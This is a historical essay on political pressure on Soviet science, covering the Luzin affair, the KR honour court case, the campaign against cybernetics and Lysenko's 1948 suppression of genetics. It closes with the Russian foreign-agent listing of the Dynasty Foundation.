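Nikolai Luzin founded the Moscow school of mathematics. From 1914 he gathered students to work on the theory of real functions and descriptive set theory, which studies the sets of real numbers that mathematicians can explicitly define. His students included Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms, and Pavel Alexandroff, who became a leading topologist. Neretin (2017), in *Nikolay Luzin, his students, adversaries, and defenders*, finds that mathematical and personal quarrels broke up the group between 1922 and 1930, and that Luzin did not understand his former students' new work. Even so, in March 1935 the Soviet Academy of Sciences confirmed him as president of its mathematical group, which in effect made him the country's chief mathematician. Most of his Moscow colleagues were unhappy with how he used the position.

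Alexandroff wanted Luzin expelled from the Academy. Academicians held their seats for life, but under government pressure the Academy had added a charter clause allowing it to expel members who neglected their duties or acted to harm the Soviet state. The Polish mathematician Wacław Sierpiński, a friend of Luzin's, knew of Alexandroff's intention by July 1935, a year before the newspapers took up the matter.

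By then the complaint about publishing abroad was several years old. *Anatomy of a Public Campaign* (Levin, 1990) traces it at least to a 1931 editorial, "Soviet mathematicians, support your journal!", in the periodical of the Moscow Mathematical Society. A group of younger mathematicians had just taken over the society, after the police arrested Luzin's teacher, Dmitri Egorov. Such an appeal was fairly harmless in itself, but it became easier to turn into a test of loyalty from 1934, when *Pravda*, the party's daily newspaper, began to promote love of the homeland.

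On 27 June 1936 Luzin praised a Moscow school's mathematics teaching in the newspaper *Izvestia*. The head teacher replied in *Pravda* on 2 July that the praise was undeserved, and the next day *Pravda* printed an anonymous article, "On enemies in Soviet masks", which accused Luzin of publishing rubbish at home while sending his best work abroad, and of taking credit for his students' results. The article also tied him to a reactionary "Moscow mathematical school" of tsarist times and suggested that his views were now also slightly fascist.

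Levin compares this last passage with a very similar one in a 1936 book by Ernst Kolman, a Marxist philosopher who helped run the Moscow party's science department. Neretin thinks Alexandroff started the attack but did not write the article. Both accounts could be right if a rival supplied the complaints and a party official added the political content.

The Academy appointed a special committee, which met five times between 7 and 15 July, while *Pravda* reported on the affair almost daily. Five of Luzin's former students, including Kolmogorov and Alexandroff, spoke against him, although Kolmogorov said little. Neretin describes Kolmogorov's and Alexandroff's accusations as scientific and ethical, and notes that Alexandroff defended Luzin several times against political accusations. Other speakers invented new political charges.

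Luzin also had capable defenders on the committee, the mathematician Sergei Bernstein and the naval engineer Alexei Krylov. Two former students with grievances against him, Pyotr Novikov and Mikhail Lavrentiev, refused to join the attack, and without them the accusers could not prove one of their main ethical charges. *Pavel Florensky and his world* (2023) adds that the French mathematician Henri Lebesgue had described Luzin in the preface to his 1930 book in a way that did not fit the accusation that he stole ideas.

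Luzin had published abroad, as his accusers charged, but so had some of them. Kolmogorov, for example, had published his axioms of probability in German in Berlin in 1933. Some Soviet journals were also printing articles in foreign languages at the time. Publishing abroad counted against Luzin because his colleagues already wanted to remove him for other reasons, some of them quite good.

The committee's resolution was much softer than *Pravda*'s article. Higher authorities supported the resolution, which displeased the newspaper's editor, Lev Mekhlis. Luzin lost his position as chief mathematician, which Kolmogorov took over in 1939, but he remained an academician. According to *The Tragedy of Mathematics in Russia*, some historians believe that Stalin gave an oral instruction to spare him, though this would be difficult to confirm. Luzin's calculus textbook for engineering students continued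 to be published and had reached 13 editions by 1942. He remained labelled a masked enemy until he died in 1950, and the Russian Academy of Sciences did not reverse the 1936 decision until 2012.

Neretin stresses that the outcome could have been much worse. With one possible exception, the accusers did not want Luzin in prison, and in July 1936 they could not foresee the mass arrests that began the following year. An expelled academician publicly known as an enemy would have been in great danger during those arrests.

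The campaign's effect on other scientists is harder to establish. Several journals drew a general lesson from it, and one declared that many publications in foreign outlets showed "spiritual poverty" and a lack of love for the homeland. When Neretin studied mathematics in Moscow in the 1970s, people around him were certain that Soviet mathematicians had stopped publishing abroad after 1936. He thinks this is wrong, and that the interruption came later and for other reasons. But the campaign had made the ordinary practice of publishing abroad suspect, and the suspicion lasted. When Levin began his research in October 1985, the government was introducing a rule that scientists had to publish even unclassified work in Soviet journals before sending it abroad.

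### Kliueva, Roskin and the honour courts

While the Soviet Union and the United States were allies in the Second World War, Soviet officials spoke of international science as a common enterprise. Nina Kliueva, a microbiologist, and her husband Grigorii Roskin, a cell biologist, were then developing a cancer treatment called KR from the parasite that causes Chagas disease. In 1946 Vasilii Parin, a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences, went to the United States and gave American scientists samples of KR and the manuscript of the couple's book about it. The Soviet authorities had approved the exchange, but early in 1947 Stalin decided to treat it as the betrayal of a state secret.

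In March 1947 the government created honour courts to try acts that were unpatriotic but not necessarily criminal, including contact with foreign science. Brigadina counts them in 82 ministries and agencies and traces the model to the courts in which tsarist army officers judged one another. The staff of a ministry elected a few colleagues as judges, who could censure or reprimand the accused or refer the case to criminal investigators. The accused could not appeal.

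A reprimand was a light penalty by the standards of the time, but the courts served mainly to make colleagues take part in the proceedings. Scientists had to judge people they worked with or listen to others denounce them, and anyone who kept quiet might look sympathetic to the accused.

The health ministry's court tried Kliueva and Roskin in June 1947 for anti-patriotic and anti-state actions, and publicly reprimanded them. *The ‘KR’ case* recounts that Georgii Miterev, who had already lost his post as health minister, was tried in August. The police arrested Parin, who had carried the manuscript, and he was sentenced to 25 years for treason, but he was free again by the end of 1953. The party leadership dropped the charges from the two honour trials in October 1959.

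Few scientists could attend the trial, so in July 1947 the party's Central Committee sent party organisations across the country a "closed letter" about the case, a confidential document that officials read out and discussed at members' meetings. The Central Committee often used such letters to explain current policy. This one described how Kliueva and Roskin had given away a Soviet discovery. It blamed their conduct on a servile attitude to the West, which it presented as common among educated people.

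The diagnosis of widespread servility gave local party officials reason to expect it among their own staff, even in institutes where no one had heard of KR. Scientists with a grudge could also accuse colleagues of it. Later in 1947 another honour court tried the geneticist Anton Zhebrak over an article in an American journal.

Abram Room's film *The Court of Honour* (1948) took the lesson to the general public. In it, two Soviet biochemists share a discovery with Americans they believe are fellow scientists, but who are really businessmen and spies. When their colleagues criticise them, the biochemists answer that science has no boundaries and that knowledge belongs to all mankind. The film presents this argument, which is close to Merton's universalism, as the excuse of guilty men.

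The change in scientists' behaviour is easier to see here than after 1936, because institutions withdrew from foreign contact too. In 1947 the Academy of Sciences stopped publishing its foreign-language journals, including the *Journal of Physics*, which had published Soviet results in English for readers abroad. Scientists had previously needed permission to send work to American colleagues, but now they had to consider that permission might not protect them, as it had not protected Parin.

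### From kowtowing to cosmopolitanism

Brigadina treats the honour courts as the first stage of the campaign against "cosmopolitans", the late Stalinist term for people who admired or served foreign culture at the expense of their own. This accusation was broader than the one against Kliueva and Roskin because it could rest on a person's attitude alone, without a manuscript or foreign visitor. In January 1949 *Pravda* attacked a group of theatre critics, most of them Jewish, as unpatriotic, and the campaign became openly antisemitic. It was most dangerous during the "doctors' plot" of 1952 and 1953, when the authorities accused mostly Jewish physicians of conspiring to murder Soviet leaders.

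A scientist who cited foreign work could now be seen as disloyal. Gerovitch observes that Soviet authors often dismissed a Western theory as bourgeois nonsense while claiming that Russians had thought of it first. These claims contradicted each other, but both were safe to make.

Hostility to foreign science continued after Stalin's death. In March 1954 the Academy's Mathematical Institute discussed the draft introduction to a survey of all of mathematics. One participant, who wanted less in it about Americans, said, "We will not promote American mathematics." Another objected that most American mathematicians came from ordinary families and had nothing to do with Wall Street. When the book came out in 1956, its introduction mentioned only one American, Oswald Veblen. It criticised him and his British collaborator J. H. C. Whitehead for failing to define geometry according to dialectical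 materialism, the official Soviet philosophy of science. The American Mathematical Society later published a translation without the attacks on mathematics in capitalist countries.

### The press campaign against cybernetics

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out the principles of cybernetics in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. Its central idea is negative feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from a target and uses the difference to correct itself, as a thermostat does. Wiener argued that animals and societies regulate themselves in the same way. He and his followers also compared the brain to a digital computer, because a neuron either fires or does not, much as a computer's switches are either on or off.

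Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) traces the Soviet campaign to a journalist who needed material, because Soviet newspapers had to fill a quota of anti-American propaganda. In January 1950, *Time* put an early computer on its cover with the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" That May, Boris Agapov, the science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, used the cover to mock capitalists who dreamed of replacing workers and soldiers with obedient robots. He singled out Wiener, whose book he had not read and seems to have known only from *Time*.

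Other writers thought that Agapov was passing on an instruction from above. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii published two attacks on cybernetics, relying mostly on Agapov and calling it a "modish pseudo-theory". Wiener had warned that computers would devalue the human brain as machines had devalued the human arm, and he meant this as a criticism of capitalism. Iaroshevskii claimed that people who thought like Wiener concluded from this warning that most of humanity must be exterminated.

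Philosophers then joined in, calling cybernetics "idealistic" because it treated information as something distinct from matter, and "mechanistic" because it reduced thought to the exchange of signals. These are opposite errors in dialectical materialism. The critics also presented cybernetics as a tool of the American military, although Wiener had refused to do military research since the bombing of Hiroshima.

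Gerovitch (2001), in *Russian Scandals*, compares the Soviet campaign against cybernetics to a parlour game in which players whisper a message around a circle and find out at the end how it has changed. He argues, there and on his web page *history of cybernetics*, that the campaign arose spontaneously from Cold War propaganda as each writer repeated and enlarged on the last. Historians had usually assumed that party and government agencies planned it. The critics' ignorance of Wiener's work and their reliance on each other support his account, as does the incoherence of their charges, which a central office would probably have made consistent.

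The campaign was partly directed from above. The party's propaganda department demanded anti-American articles, and after Agapov's article libraries withdrew Wiener's book, which journalists had no power to order. Gerovitch's argument best explains why cybernetics became a target at all. Without the quota and the general fear of missing a signal, one article based on a magazine cover would hardly have mattered.

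### Computing without cybernetics

The government was meanwhile building computers as fast as it could. In January 1950, the month of the *Time* cover, it secretly ordered rival projects to build large machines at the Academy and the Ministry of Machine-Building. Lavrentiev, who had stayed out of the attack on Luzin, took charge of the Academy's computing institute that March. In September he showed his staff photographs of an American military computer and told them they were 10 to 15 years behind. In December 1951, a small group in Kiev under Sergei Lebedev produced the first working Soviet computer that stored its program in its own memory, as modern computers do. Nuclear weapons and missile researchers began using it immediately.

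These specialists protected computing by giving up cybernetics to its critics. In a secret 1952 report, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh called comparisons between computers and the brain "totally absurd". They presented the computer as a large calculator with no bearing on biology or society, and the critics accepted the distinction. Even writers who called cybernetics a pseudoscience praised the computer as a real achievement.

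Soviet scientists and engineers mainly changed the words they used. Engineers wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". A colleague advised Lebedev against using "logical operations", because logic was considered a subject for philosophers. The Russian editor of Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". In his preface he denounced Wiener and then recommended Shannon's results for their great practical importance. With precautions like these, most Western technical literature on computing appeared in Russian within two years, but the Russian translation of Wiener's *Cybernetics* was delayed by ten years.

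Soviet researchers in the early 1950s made almost no use of computers in biology or economics, where Americans were starting to apply them. The press campaign was only one reason. Military users took nearly all the available computer time, and Georgii Grechko, a cosmonaut who had worked on the Academy's machine in the mid-1950s, remembered that astronomers got perhaps five minutes. Gerovitch gives even more weight to secrecy. In 1949 the censors blocked the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers, although its author, Fedor Maiorov, had used only published sources. Two years later he appealed to the Central Committee, which allowed the book to appear only as a classified publication.

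### The rehabilitation of cybernetics

Stalin died in March 1953, and five months later the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. Weapons scientists now had the standing to challenge the ideologists. Anatolii Kitov, who had reported on Western computing for the Ministry of Defence, began to lecture on cybernetics that year. He then wrote a defence of the field and persuaded two well-known mathematicians, Sergei Sobolev and Alexei Lyapunov, to sign it with him.

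"The Main Features of Cybernetics", by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov, appeared in the summer of 1955 in *Problems of Philosophy*, which had previously printed attacks on cybernetics. The three men had read Wiener in the classified sections of military libraries. They made little effort to reconcile cybernetics with dialectical materialism and argued in effect that because cybernetics worked, it must be ideologically sound. The same issue contained a favourable article on cybernetics by Kolman, whose prose resembled *Pravda*'s attack on Luzin. Sobolev had also spoken against Luzin in 1936.

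Cybernetics then became a refuge for other fields. Geneticists could call their work "biological cybernetics", and mathematical economists theirs "economic cybernetics". In 1961 the Communist Party's new programme named cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism, and newspapers that had once mocked thinking robots wrote about "machines of communism". Some researchers proposed a national computer network to manage the whole economy. The idea alarmed the CIA, and in October 1962 one of President Kennedy's advisers warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics could bring "a tremendous advantage".

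Soviet ministries were unwilling to share information or power, and in the 1970s each built its own computer system, incompatible with the others. By Gerovitch's figures, the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. Gerovitch judges that cybernetics had already declined into a shallow fashion by the end of the 1960s. The country had officially embraced it without carrying out the reforms its supporters wanted.

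### What came from above and what came from below

Stalin mattered most in the KR affair. The exchange had been approved, so nobody could have prosecuted it until he decided that it was treason. The government also supplied the court and the letter. It needed people lower down mainly to take part. Colleagues had to serve as judges and accusers, and party members had to discuss the letter and look for similar cases.

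Luzin's rivals needed much less from the leadership. They had the grievance, the evidence and a plan to expel him at least a year before *Pravda* took up the case. But they could not remove an academician on their own, and Levin points out that Kolman could not simply have ordered it either, so a public campaign was more or less unavoidable. The rivals needed a newspaper to turn their complaints into a national matter and the authorities' permission for the Academy to act. The authorities did set the campaign's limits, allowing the rivals to take his position but not his membership.

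The critics of cybernetics received a demand for anti-American material but no further instructions. Unlike Alexandroff and his allies, who competed with Luzin for control of Soviet mathematics, critics such as Agapov and Iaroshevskii had no stake in computing and gained only a reputation for vigilance. In 1950 there was no group of Soviet cyberneticians with professorships to lose, so the critics attacked books, words and possible uses of computers more than people.

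The source of the pressure also affected how easily others could undo the damage. Kliueva and Roskin waited until 1959 for the party leadership to clear them. Luzin's formal rehabilitation took 76 years, partly because the mathematicians who had defeated him ran the profession for decades and did not want to reopen the case. There was no verdict against cybernetics to overturn, and after Stalin died, three scientists with military credentials could restore its standing with a single article.

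## How a party ruling suppressed Soviet genetics in 1948

Unlike Soviet cybernetics, Soviet genetics already had institutes, professors and textbooks when the party suppressed it. By the mid-1930s its geneticists were doing some of the best work in the world, as Ptushenko (2021) recounts in *The pushback against state interference in science*. In August 1948 a party ruling ended the teaching of genetics and most research in it. The ruling favoured Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, who denied that genes exist. Lysenkoism means both his doctrine that organisms inherit characteristics their parents acquired and the political campaign that imposed it on Soviet biology.

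### Genes and acquired characteristics

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brno, crossed tall peas with dwarf ones in the 1850s and 1860s. Every plant in the first generation was tall, but when these plants fertilised themselves, about a quarter of their offspring were dwarf. Mendel inferred that each plant has two copies of a hereditary factor, later called a gene, and passes one at random to each offspring. If T is the tall version and t the dwarf one, the first generation is all Tt. Its offspring are TT, Tt, tT or tt with equal probability, and only the tt plants are dwarf, which explains the quarter. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in New York later showed, using fruit flies, that genes lie on the chromosomes in the cell nucleus.

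The German zoologist August Weismann argued that changes to the body during life do not reach the hereditary material. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen tested a similar idea with beans. Beans from a single self-fertilising line differ in size because some grow in better conditions. If plants inherited such differences, the largest beans would produce larger offspring than the smallest, but Johannsen found that the offspring of both had the same average size. Lysenko rejected Johannsen's principle (Soyfer, 2001).

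Lysenko made his name with vernalisation, the chilling of moistened seed before sowing. Winter wheat needs a period of cold before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn and may lose it to frost. If they chill the seed first and sow it in spring, it can ripen the same year. This effect is real, and researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied it before Lysenko without finding that it increased yields. Lysenko claimed that it raised yields greatly and also changed the plant's heredity.

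In 1929 four leading Soviet specialists called vernalisation promising and recommended thorough trials. In 1931 the government ordered farms to use it without waiting for those trials. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that by 1935 the technique had proved too laborious to be practical and sometimes harmful, because treated seed germinated less well. Lysenko blamed enemies for the failure.

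Lysenko also claimed to have turned winter wheat permanently into spring wheat. Proving this would require pure seed, many plants and untreated controls, because a few stray spring-wheat seeds in the sample would thrive while the winter plants failed, which would look like a transformation. Lysenko rejected statistics and seldom used proper controls. The botanist Eric Ashby, who spent a year in Moscow with the Australian legation, visited Lysenko's laboratory several times and concluded that the experiments had proved none of his claims against Mendel.

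One of the clearest tests of Mendel's ratio came from Lysenko's follower Natalia Ermolaeva, who reported in 1939 that many families of peas departed from it. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov replied the next year that chance alone produces such departures. In families of 20 plants, for example, Mendel's rule predicts an average of 15 with the more common trait, but only about one family in five will have exactly 15, and about four in five will have between 13 and 17. Kolmogorov showed that Ermolaeva's families varied about as much as Mendel's rule predicts. Lysenko answered that biological laws do not resemble mathematical ones.

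The inheritance of acquired characteristics still had some defenders outside the Soviet Union, especially in France and Germany. Borinskaya and her co-authors observe that Lysenko's scientific reputation was poor even among them.

### How foreign ties became a liability

Nikolai Vavilov led Soviet genetics and plant breeding. He visited about 50 countries to collect seeds, which he believed could help end hunger. In 1929 he became the first president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. The government encouraged foreign contacts in those years. Hermann Muller, an American who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations, worked in Vavilov's Institute of Genetics for about four years, and Soviet geneticists went to Germany and the United States to train.

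In 1935 Lysenko presented his ideas as a continuation of the work of Ivan Michurin, a celebrated Russian fruit breeder who had just died. Michurin had bred new varieties by crossing distantly related plants, and his main ideas had nothing in common with Lysenko's, but he gave Lysenko a Russian predecessor. Lysenko's supporters called their doctrine "Michurinist biology" and named the opposing one "Mendelism-Weismannism-Morganism", after three foreigners. Krementsov (1996), in *A "Second Front" in Soviet Genetics*, considers this appeal to native roots a major reason geneticists lost ground in the 1930s, since they stressed their unity with Western colleagues just as the government was turning isolationist.

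The Soviet government had agreed to hold the Seventh International Congress of Genetics in Moscow in 1937, but the Politburo, the party's top committee, cancelled it at the end of 1936. Geneticists persuaded the Politburo to allow a congress in 1938, but by then the international organisers had decided on Edinburgh in 1939. They chose Vavilov as president and invited about fifty others from the Soviet Union, but the Soviet authorities let none of them attend. Western geneticists generally blamed Lysenko for the lost contact. Krementsov disagrees, because the government was cutting ties with the West in every field.

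Meanwhile, Lysenko was taking over the institutions. The regime shot the agricultural academy's president and both his deputies, and between 1936 and 1938 it shot 12 of the academy's 52 academicians. Lysenko became president in 1938. Vavilov had earlier helped him in good faith, at the request of the agriculture commissar. In June 1939, Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of government, accusing Vavilov of making anti-Soviet statements and giving the impression that the country persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940. Borinskaya and her co-authors believe the letter prompted the arrest, although it was sent about a year earlier. Vavilov died of starvation in prison in early 1943.

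Foreign ties had been a liability for Soviet scientists, but the war made them useful. The government used scientists to ask for Western help, and geneticists took the opportunity to seek support against Lysenko. Anton Zhebrak, a wheat geneticist and party member, went to San Francisco in 1945 for the founding conference of the United Nations. He lectured at Berkeley and told American colleagues that their support against Lysenko was tremendously important. He had seen Molotov shortly before he left, and Krementsov thinks Molotov may have approved the plan.

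The Americans responded enthusiastically. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian-born geneticist in New York, translated Lysenko's book *Heredity and Its Variability* so that readers could judge it themselves. He and his colleagues also arranged for the main biological journals to review it. They kept politics out of their criticism to avoid provoking Soviet officials. In Moscow, Zhebrak told the party leadership that Lysenko was damaging the country's international prestige.

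Lysenko's supporters replied that genetics was "bourgeois" and foreign, a charge that had worked before the war. In August 1946 they complained to the Central Committee secretary Andrei Zhdanov and sent him translations of fourteen Western publications. Zhdanov did not answer, and a second letter two months later also went unanswered. That December the Academy of Sciences elected the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin a corresponding member over Lysenko's objections.

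### The attack on Zhebrak

The charge succeeded in 1947, after relations with the United States had worsened. On 2 September *Pravda* published Laptev's *Antipatriotic Acts Under the Guise of 'Scientific' Criticism* (1947), which attacked Zhebrak for an article that *Science had printed almost two years earlier*. Zhebrak wrote the article in reply to Karl Sax, an American who argued that the Soviet state suppressed biology. *Time*'s *Renegade Russian* said the article looked to Americans like an able defence of the freedom of Soviet science.

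Zhebrak had defended Soviet science partly by separating it from Lysenko. He wrote that the government had honoured Lysenko for his work in agriculture, not for his genetics, which Zhebrak called naive and speculative. Laptev treated this as slander of a compatriot in a hostile foreign journal. Zhebrak had also written that Russians and Americans together "are building a general biology on a worldwide scale", a view that fits what Merton called universalism. Laptev quoted this statement and called it the source of Zhebrak's anti-patriotism.

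Laptev counted foreign approval in Lysenko's favour and against his critics. He quoted several British and American readers who had protested against Western attacks on Lysenko, and called their judgements truthful and objective. But he considered it suspicious that *Science* had prominently published an article by Dubinin on Soviet genetics. An official Soviet committee had asked Dubinin to write the article for Western readers. Official approval did not protect him once the policy changed, just as it had not protected Vasilii Parin, who had taken KR to the United States.

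An honour court tried Zhebrak later that year. Leading biologists still criticised Lysenko's theories at Moscow University conferences in November 1947 and February 1948, and four of them did so in the *Literary Gazette*.

On 27 October 1947, Lysenko wrote to Stalin that Western countries developed genetics to serve eugenics and racism rather than agriculture, and asked for administrative measures against it. Eugenicists had appealed to genetics, but their misuse of it was not evidence that genes do not exist. Stalin replied within four days that Michurin's concept was the only scientific one, and promised the party's support.

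Other officials either did not know of this promise or did not take it as final. On 10 April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, Andrei Zhdanov's son and the head of the party's science section, criticised Lysenko in a lecture. Stalin was furious, and Yuri had to write him a letter of repentance. In *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee*, he confessed that he had looked for a "rational seed" in his opponents' views when he should have fought them.

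### The session of July and August 1948

Lysenko and Georgii Malenkov, a party secretary, prepared the ruling with Stalin. Lysenko's draft speech reached Stalin's country house on 23 July, according to Medvedev (2003) in *Stalin och Lysenko*. On the evening of 27 July, Lysenko and Malenkov met Stalin in the Kremlin to get his approval. The agricultural academy opened its session on 31 July before about 700 researchers, agronomists, livestock specialists, economists and machinery operators. The authorities had just appointed 35 new full members of the academy, 15 of whom would speak in support of Lysenko.

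Lysenko's speech took up the whole first day, 31 July. He divided biology into two camps, calling the idea of a hereditary substance idealistic and the inheritance of acquired characteristics materialistic. The next day the participants visited his experimental farm to see branching wheat, whose heads carry extra side branches. Stalin had personally given him 200 grams of the seed in late 1946. Lysenko had promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms per hectare, although ordinary wheat then yielded 700 to 800 and he knew that earlier attempts to farm branching wheat had failed.

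Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. They did not attack Lysenko's claimed successes, but asked that research continue and that different schools be free to argue. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. The geneticist Joseph Rapoport described how chemicals could produce useful mutations and correctly predicted that biologists would soon understand the nature of the gene. Other speakers called the geneticists "fly breeders" and said their subject was hostile to practice. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to produce a rust-resistant wheat, but credited it to Michurin.

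Some of the eight still hoped that the party would stay out of the dispute. Lysenko ended that hope in his closing remarks on 7 August. He said that someone had sent him a note asking about the Central Committee's attitude, and he answered that the Committee "has examined my report and approved it". Lysenko's *Concluding Remarks on the Report on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948) records that the audience rose in an ovation. The translation dates the remarks to 5 August, but the session they closed ran until the 7th.

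Three of the eight recanted immediately. Zhebrak followed in a letter to *Pravda*, which Time's *Dear Teacher* quoted. He wrote that, as a party member, he could not keep views the Central Committee had judged wrong, but he did not claim that anyone had shown him an error in his genetics. Three others eventually recanted, and only Rapoport refused. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

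### The orders and the dismissals

The Central Committee's secretariat began replacing people on 9 August. It removed Vasilii Nemchinov, who had defended his staff at the session, as director of the Timiryazev agricultural academy in Moscow. Prezent took over the biology faculty at Moscow University and later a department in Leningrad.

On 23 August Sergei Kaftanov, the minister of higher education, ordered the dismissal of staff who had "actively fought against Michurinists" and failed to educate students in the new biology. He also told heads of institutions to restructure teaching and research around Lysenko's doctrine. Officials withdrew and destroyed several textbooks, along with mutant strains collected for experiments.

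On 26 August the Academy of Sciences of the USSR abolished Dubinin's laboratory for its "anti-scientific positions", closed two other laboratories and revised the research plans for 1948 to 1950, in a decree reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Michurinist Biology*. Its accompanying resolution, *On the Question of the Status and Problems of Biological Science* (1948), called genetics "anti-national" and demanded a struggle against "servility to foreign pseudo-science". The Russian word translated as "anti-national", *antinarodnyi*, can also mean "against the people", so the charge combined class and nation.

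Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president and Nikolai's brother, publicly endorsed Lysenko's doctrine but wrote in his diary that everything was sad and shameful. His compromise allowed the Academy to carry out its own purge, and it lost fewer staff than the universities did.

The most precise figure for the dismissals comes from the biologist Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy commission on the history of Soviet genetics. In a statement quoted by Borinskaya and her co-authors, he wrote that 127 teachers, including 66 professors, lost their jobs in the autumn of 1948 alone, and that "several thousands" of people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions after the session. Strunnikov was well placed to know, but the second figure is a rough estimate and includes people who kept a job.

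Local counts suggest that the national total for all staff was higher than 127. More than 50 people lost their positions in the Siberian town of Tomsk, and Moscow University dismissed dozens of leading biologists. These counts may include researchers and administrators as well as teachers, and some removals may have come later. Well over a hundred people very likely lost teaching posts within months. The claim that thousands suffered some professional penalty is plausible but much less well documented.

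### Stalin's edits

Stalin's changes to Lysenko's speech complicate the common view that the ruling is the clearest case of Marxist ideology overriding science. The historian Kirill Rossianov examined the corrected draft in *Editing Nature* (1993). Where Lysenko had written that all science is class-based, meaning that workers and capitalists each have their own, Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" in the margin and asked about mathematics and Darwinism. He cut a whole section on the false foundations of "bourgeois" biology, and in many other places he replaced "bourgeois" with words like "idealistic" or "reactionary".

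Stalin also changed the title of Lysenko's speech. According to Medvedev, the draft was called "On the Situation in Soviet Biological Science", but the agricultural academy published the proceedings as *О положении в биологической науке* (1948), "On the Situation in Biological Science". Without "Soviet", the title no longer suggests that each country has its own biology. The edited speech claimed that Lysenko's biology was true, and genetics false, for everyone.

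Stalin's mockery was probably sincere, because in 1950 he also rejected the theory that language is class-based, so it is hard to argue that he suppressed genetics out of belief in a separate proletarian science. Ideology still mattered, because he kept the official philosophy's contrast between materialism and idealism and assumed that the party could decide which theory was materialist. The edited speech resembles the lip service to universalism that Merton described in Germany, since it presented one standard for everyone but left a political authority to apply it.

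The edits also did not stop the campaign from labelling genetics as foreign. *Soviet Biology*, an English edition of the speech, still praised "the new Soviet biology" and complained of "reactionary biology abroad". Three weeks later, the Academy again called genetics a "reactionary bourgeois movement" in its resolution. Officials evidently found the old vocabulary useful, whatever Stalin thought of the theory behind it.

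### Why genetics fell

David Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), traced Lysenko's success to the crisis in Soviet farming and the self-deception of officials who wanted quick results. He thought Marxist theory mainly supplied justifications. The record of the 1930s supports him well. Forced collectivisation had wrecked agriculture, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933. Breeders told the government that developing a new variety took at least 12 years, by Soyfer's account, and Lysenko promised one in two and a half years.

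Another famine after the war killed about two million people and gave Stalin a reason to hope for branching wheat. But Joravsky's account explains the timing less well, because food was desperately short in 1946 and early 1947, when the party apparatus was ignoring Lysenko's supporters and promoting geneticists.

Krementsov attributes the timing to the Cold War. He suggests that the party leadership probably had no special bias against genetics just after the war, and that it suppressed genetics when the conflict between the former allies reached a climax in the summer of 1948. The complaints to the Central Committee are strong evidence for this explanation, because the same people made much the same accusation in 1946 and 1947 with opposite results.

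This explanation has two difficulties. The Cold War affected every science, but the party did not abolish physics or mathematics. And seven months after *Pravda* attacked Zhebrak, Yuri Zhdanov, the party's own head of science, still thought he could criticise Lysenko in a lecture. Hostility to the West had made geneticists vulnerable, but it took Stalin's intervention to settle the dispute. Borinskaya and her co-authors go further and argue that Lysenko was certain to win, partly because his doctrine fitted Stalin's belief in the inheritance of acquired characteristics. "Certain" seems too strong for 1946, but Stalin's letter of October 1947 shows that he favoured Lysenko's position well before the session.

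Nils Roll-Hansen's *The Lysenko Effect* (2005) places more of the responsibility on science policy and on scientists themselves. Soviet officials and many researchers agreed that science should be judged by its practical results, which made it hard to resist Lysenko when he promised them. This account fits with specialists calling vernalisation promising in 1929 and with Vavilov helping Lysenko. It explains much less about 1948, when most leading biologists opposed Lysenko and the state overruled them. A fair practical test would also have favoured the geneticists, whose crop varieties were already growing on millions of hectares.

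According to Kojevnikov (1997), the most common interpretation is that the party wanted to create a Marxist or specifically Soviet science. Kojevnikov (1998) disputes this, pointing out that critics of Stalinism made Lysenko the leading example of ideology applied to science. He compares the postwar scientific debates to party rituals in which members could argue until the leadership decided and then had to submit. Zhebrak's reason for recanting fits this pattern closely. But the ritual cannot explain why Lysenko won, because Stalin had approved Lysenko's speech before the debate began.

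Calling genetics foreign took away the geneticists' best defence. In 1945 Zhebrak could quote American praise to Molotov as a reason to support genetics, but two years later *Pravda* used his American connections to accuse him of disloyalty. The label does not explain why Stalin preferred Lysenko, since Stalin himself removed some of that language from Lysenko's 1948 speech.

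## How laws and grant rules test research for national loyalty

Governments can use administrative criteria to test research for national loyalty without arguing about the science. Officials can ask whether a foundation's money came from abroad, whether a university has a campus in its home country, or whether a project serves the national interest, and they need no scientific knowledge to answer. Lysenko's supporters, by contrast, had to argue that genetics was false, and Bieberbach had to explain how a correct theorem could be un-German. Researchers judged by administrative criteria gain little by defending their results, and have to rely on courts, legislators or publicity.

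### Foreign agents and undesirable organisations in Russia

The Dynasty Foundation was the largest private funder of physics research in Russia, according to Physics Today's *Private Russian science foundation to be dissolved* (2015). Dmitry Zimin, a radio engineer who had made a fortune in telecommunications, founded it in 2002. It gave grants to young physicists, ran competitions for science teachers and organised public lectures. In February 2015 the minister of education and science presented Zimin with a state award for "loyalty to science", according to an article archived by the Ukrainian human rights group KHPG. Three months later, the Justice Ministry put his foundation on its register of foreign agents.

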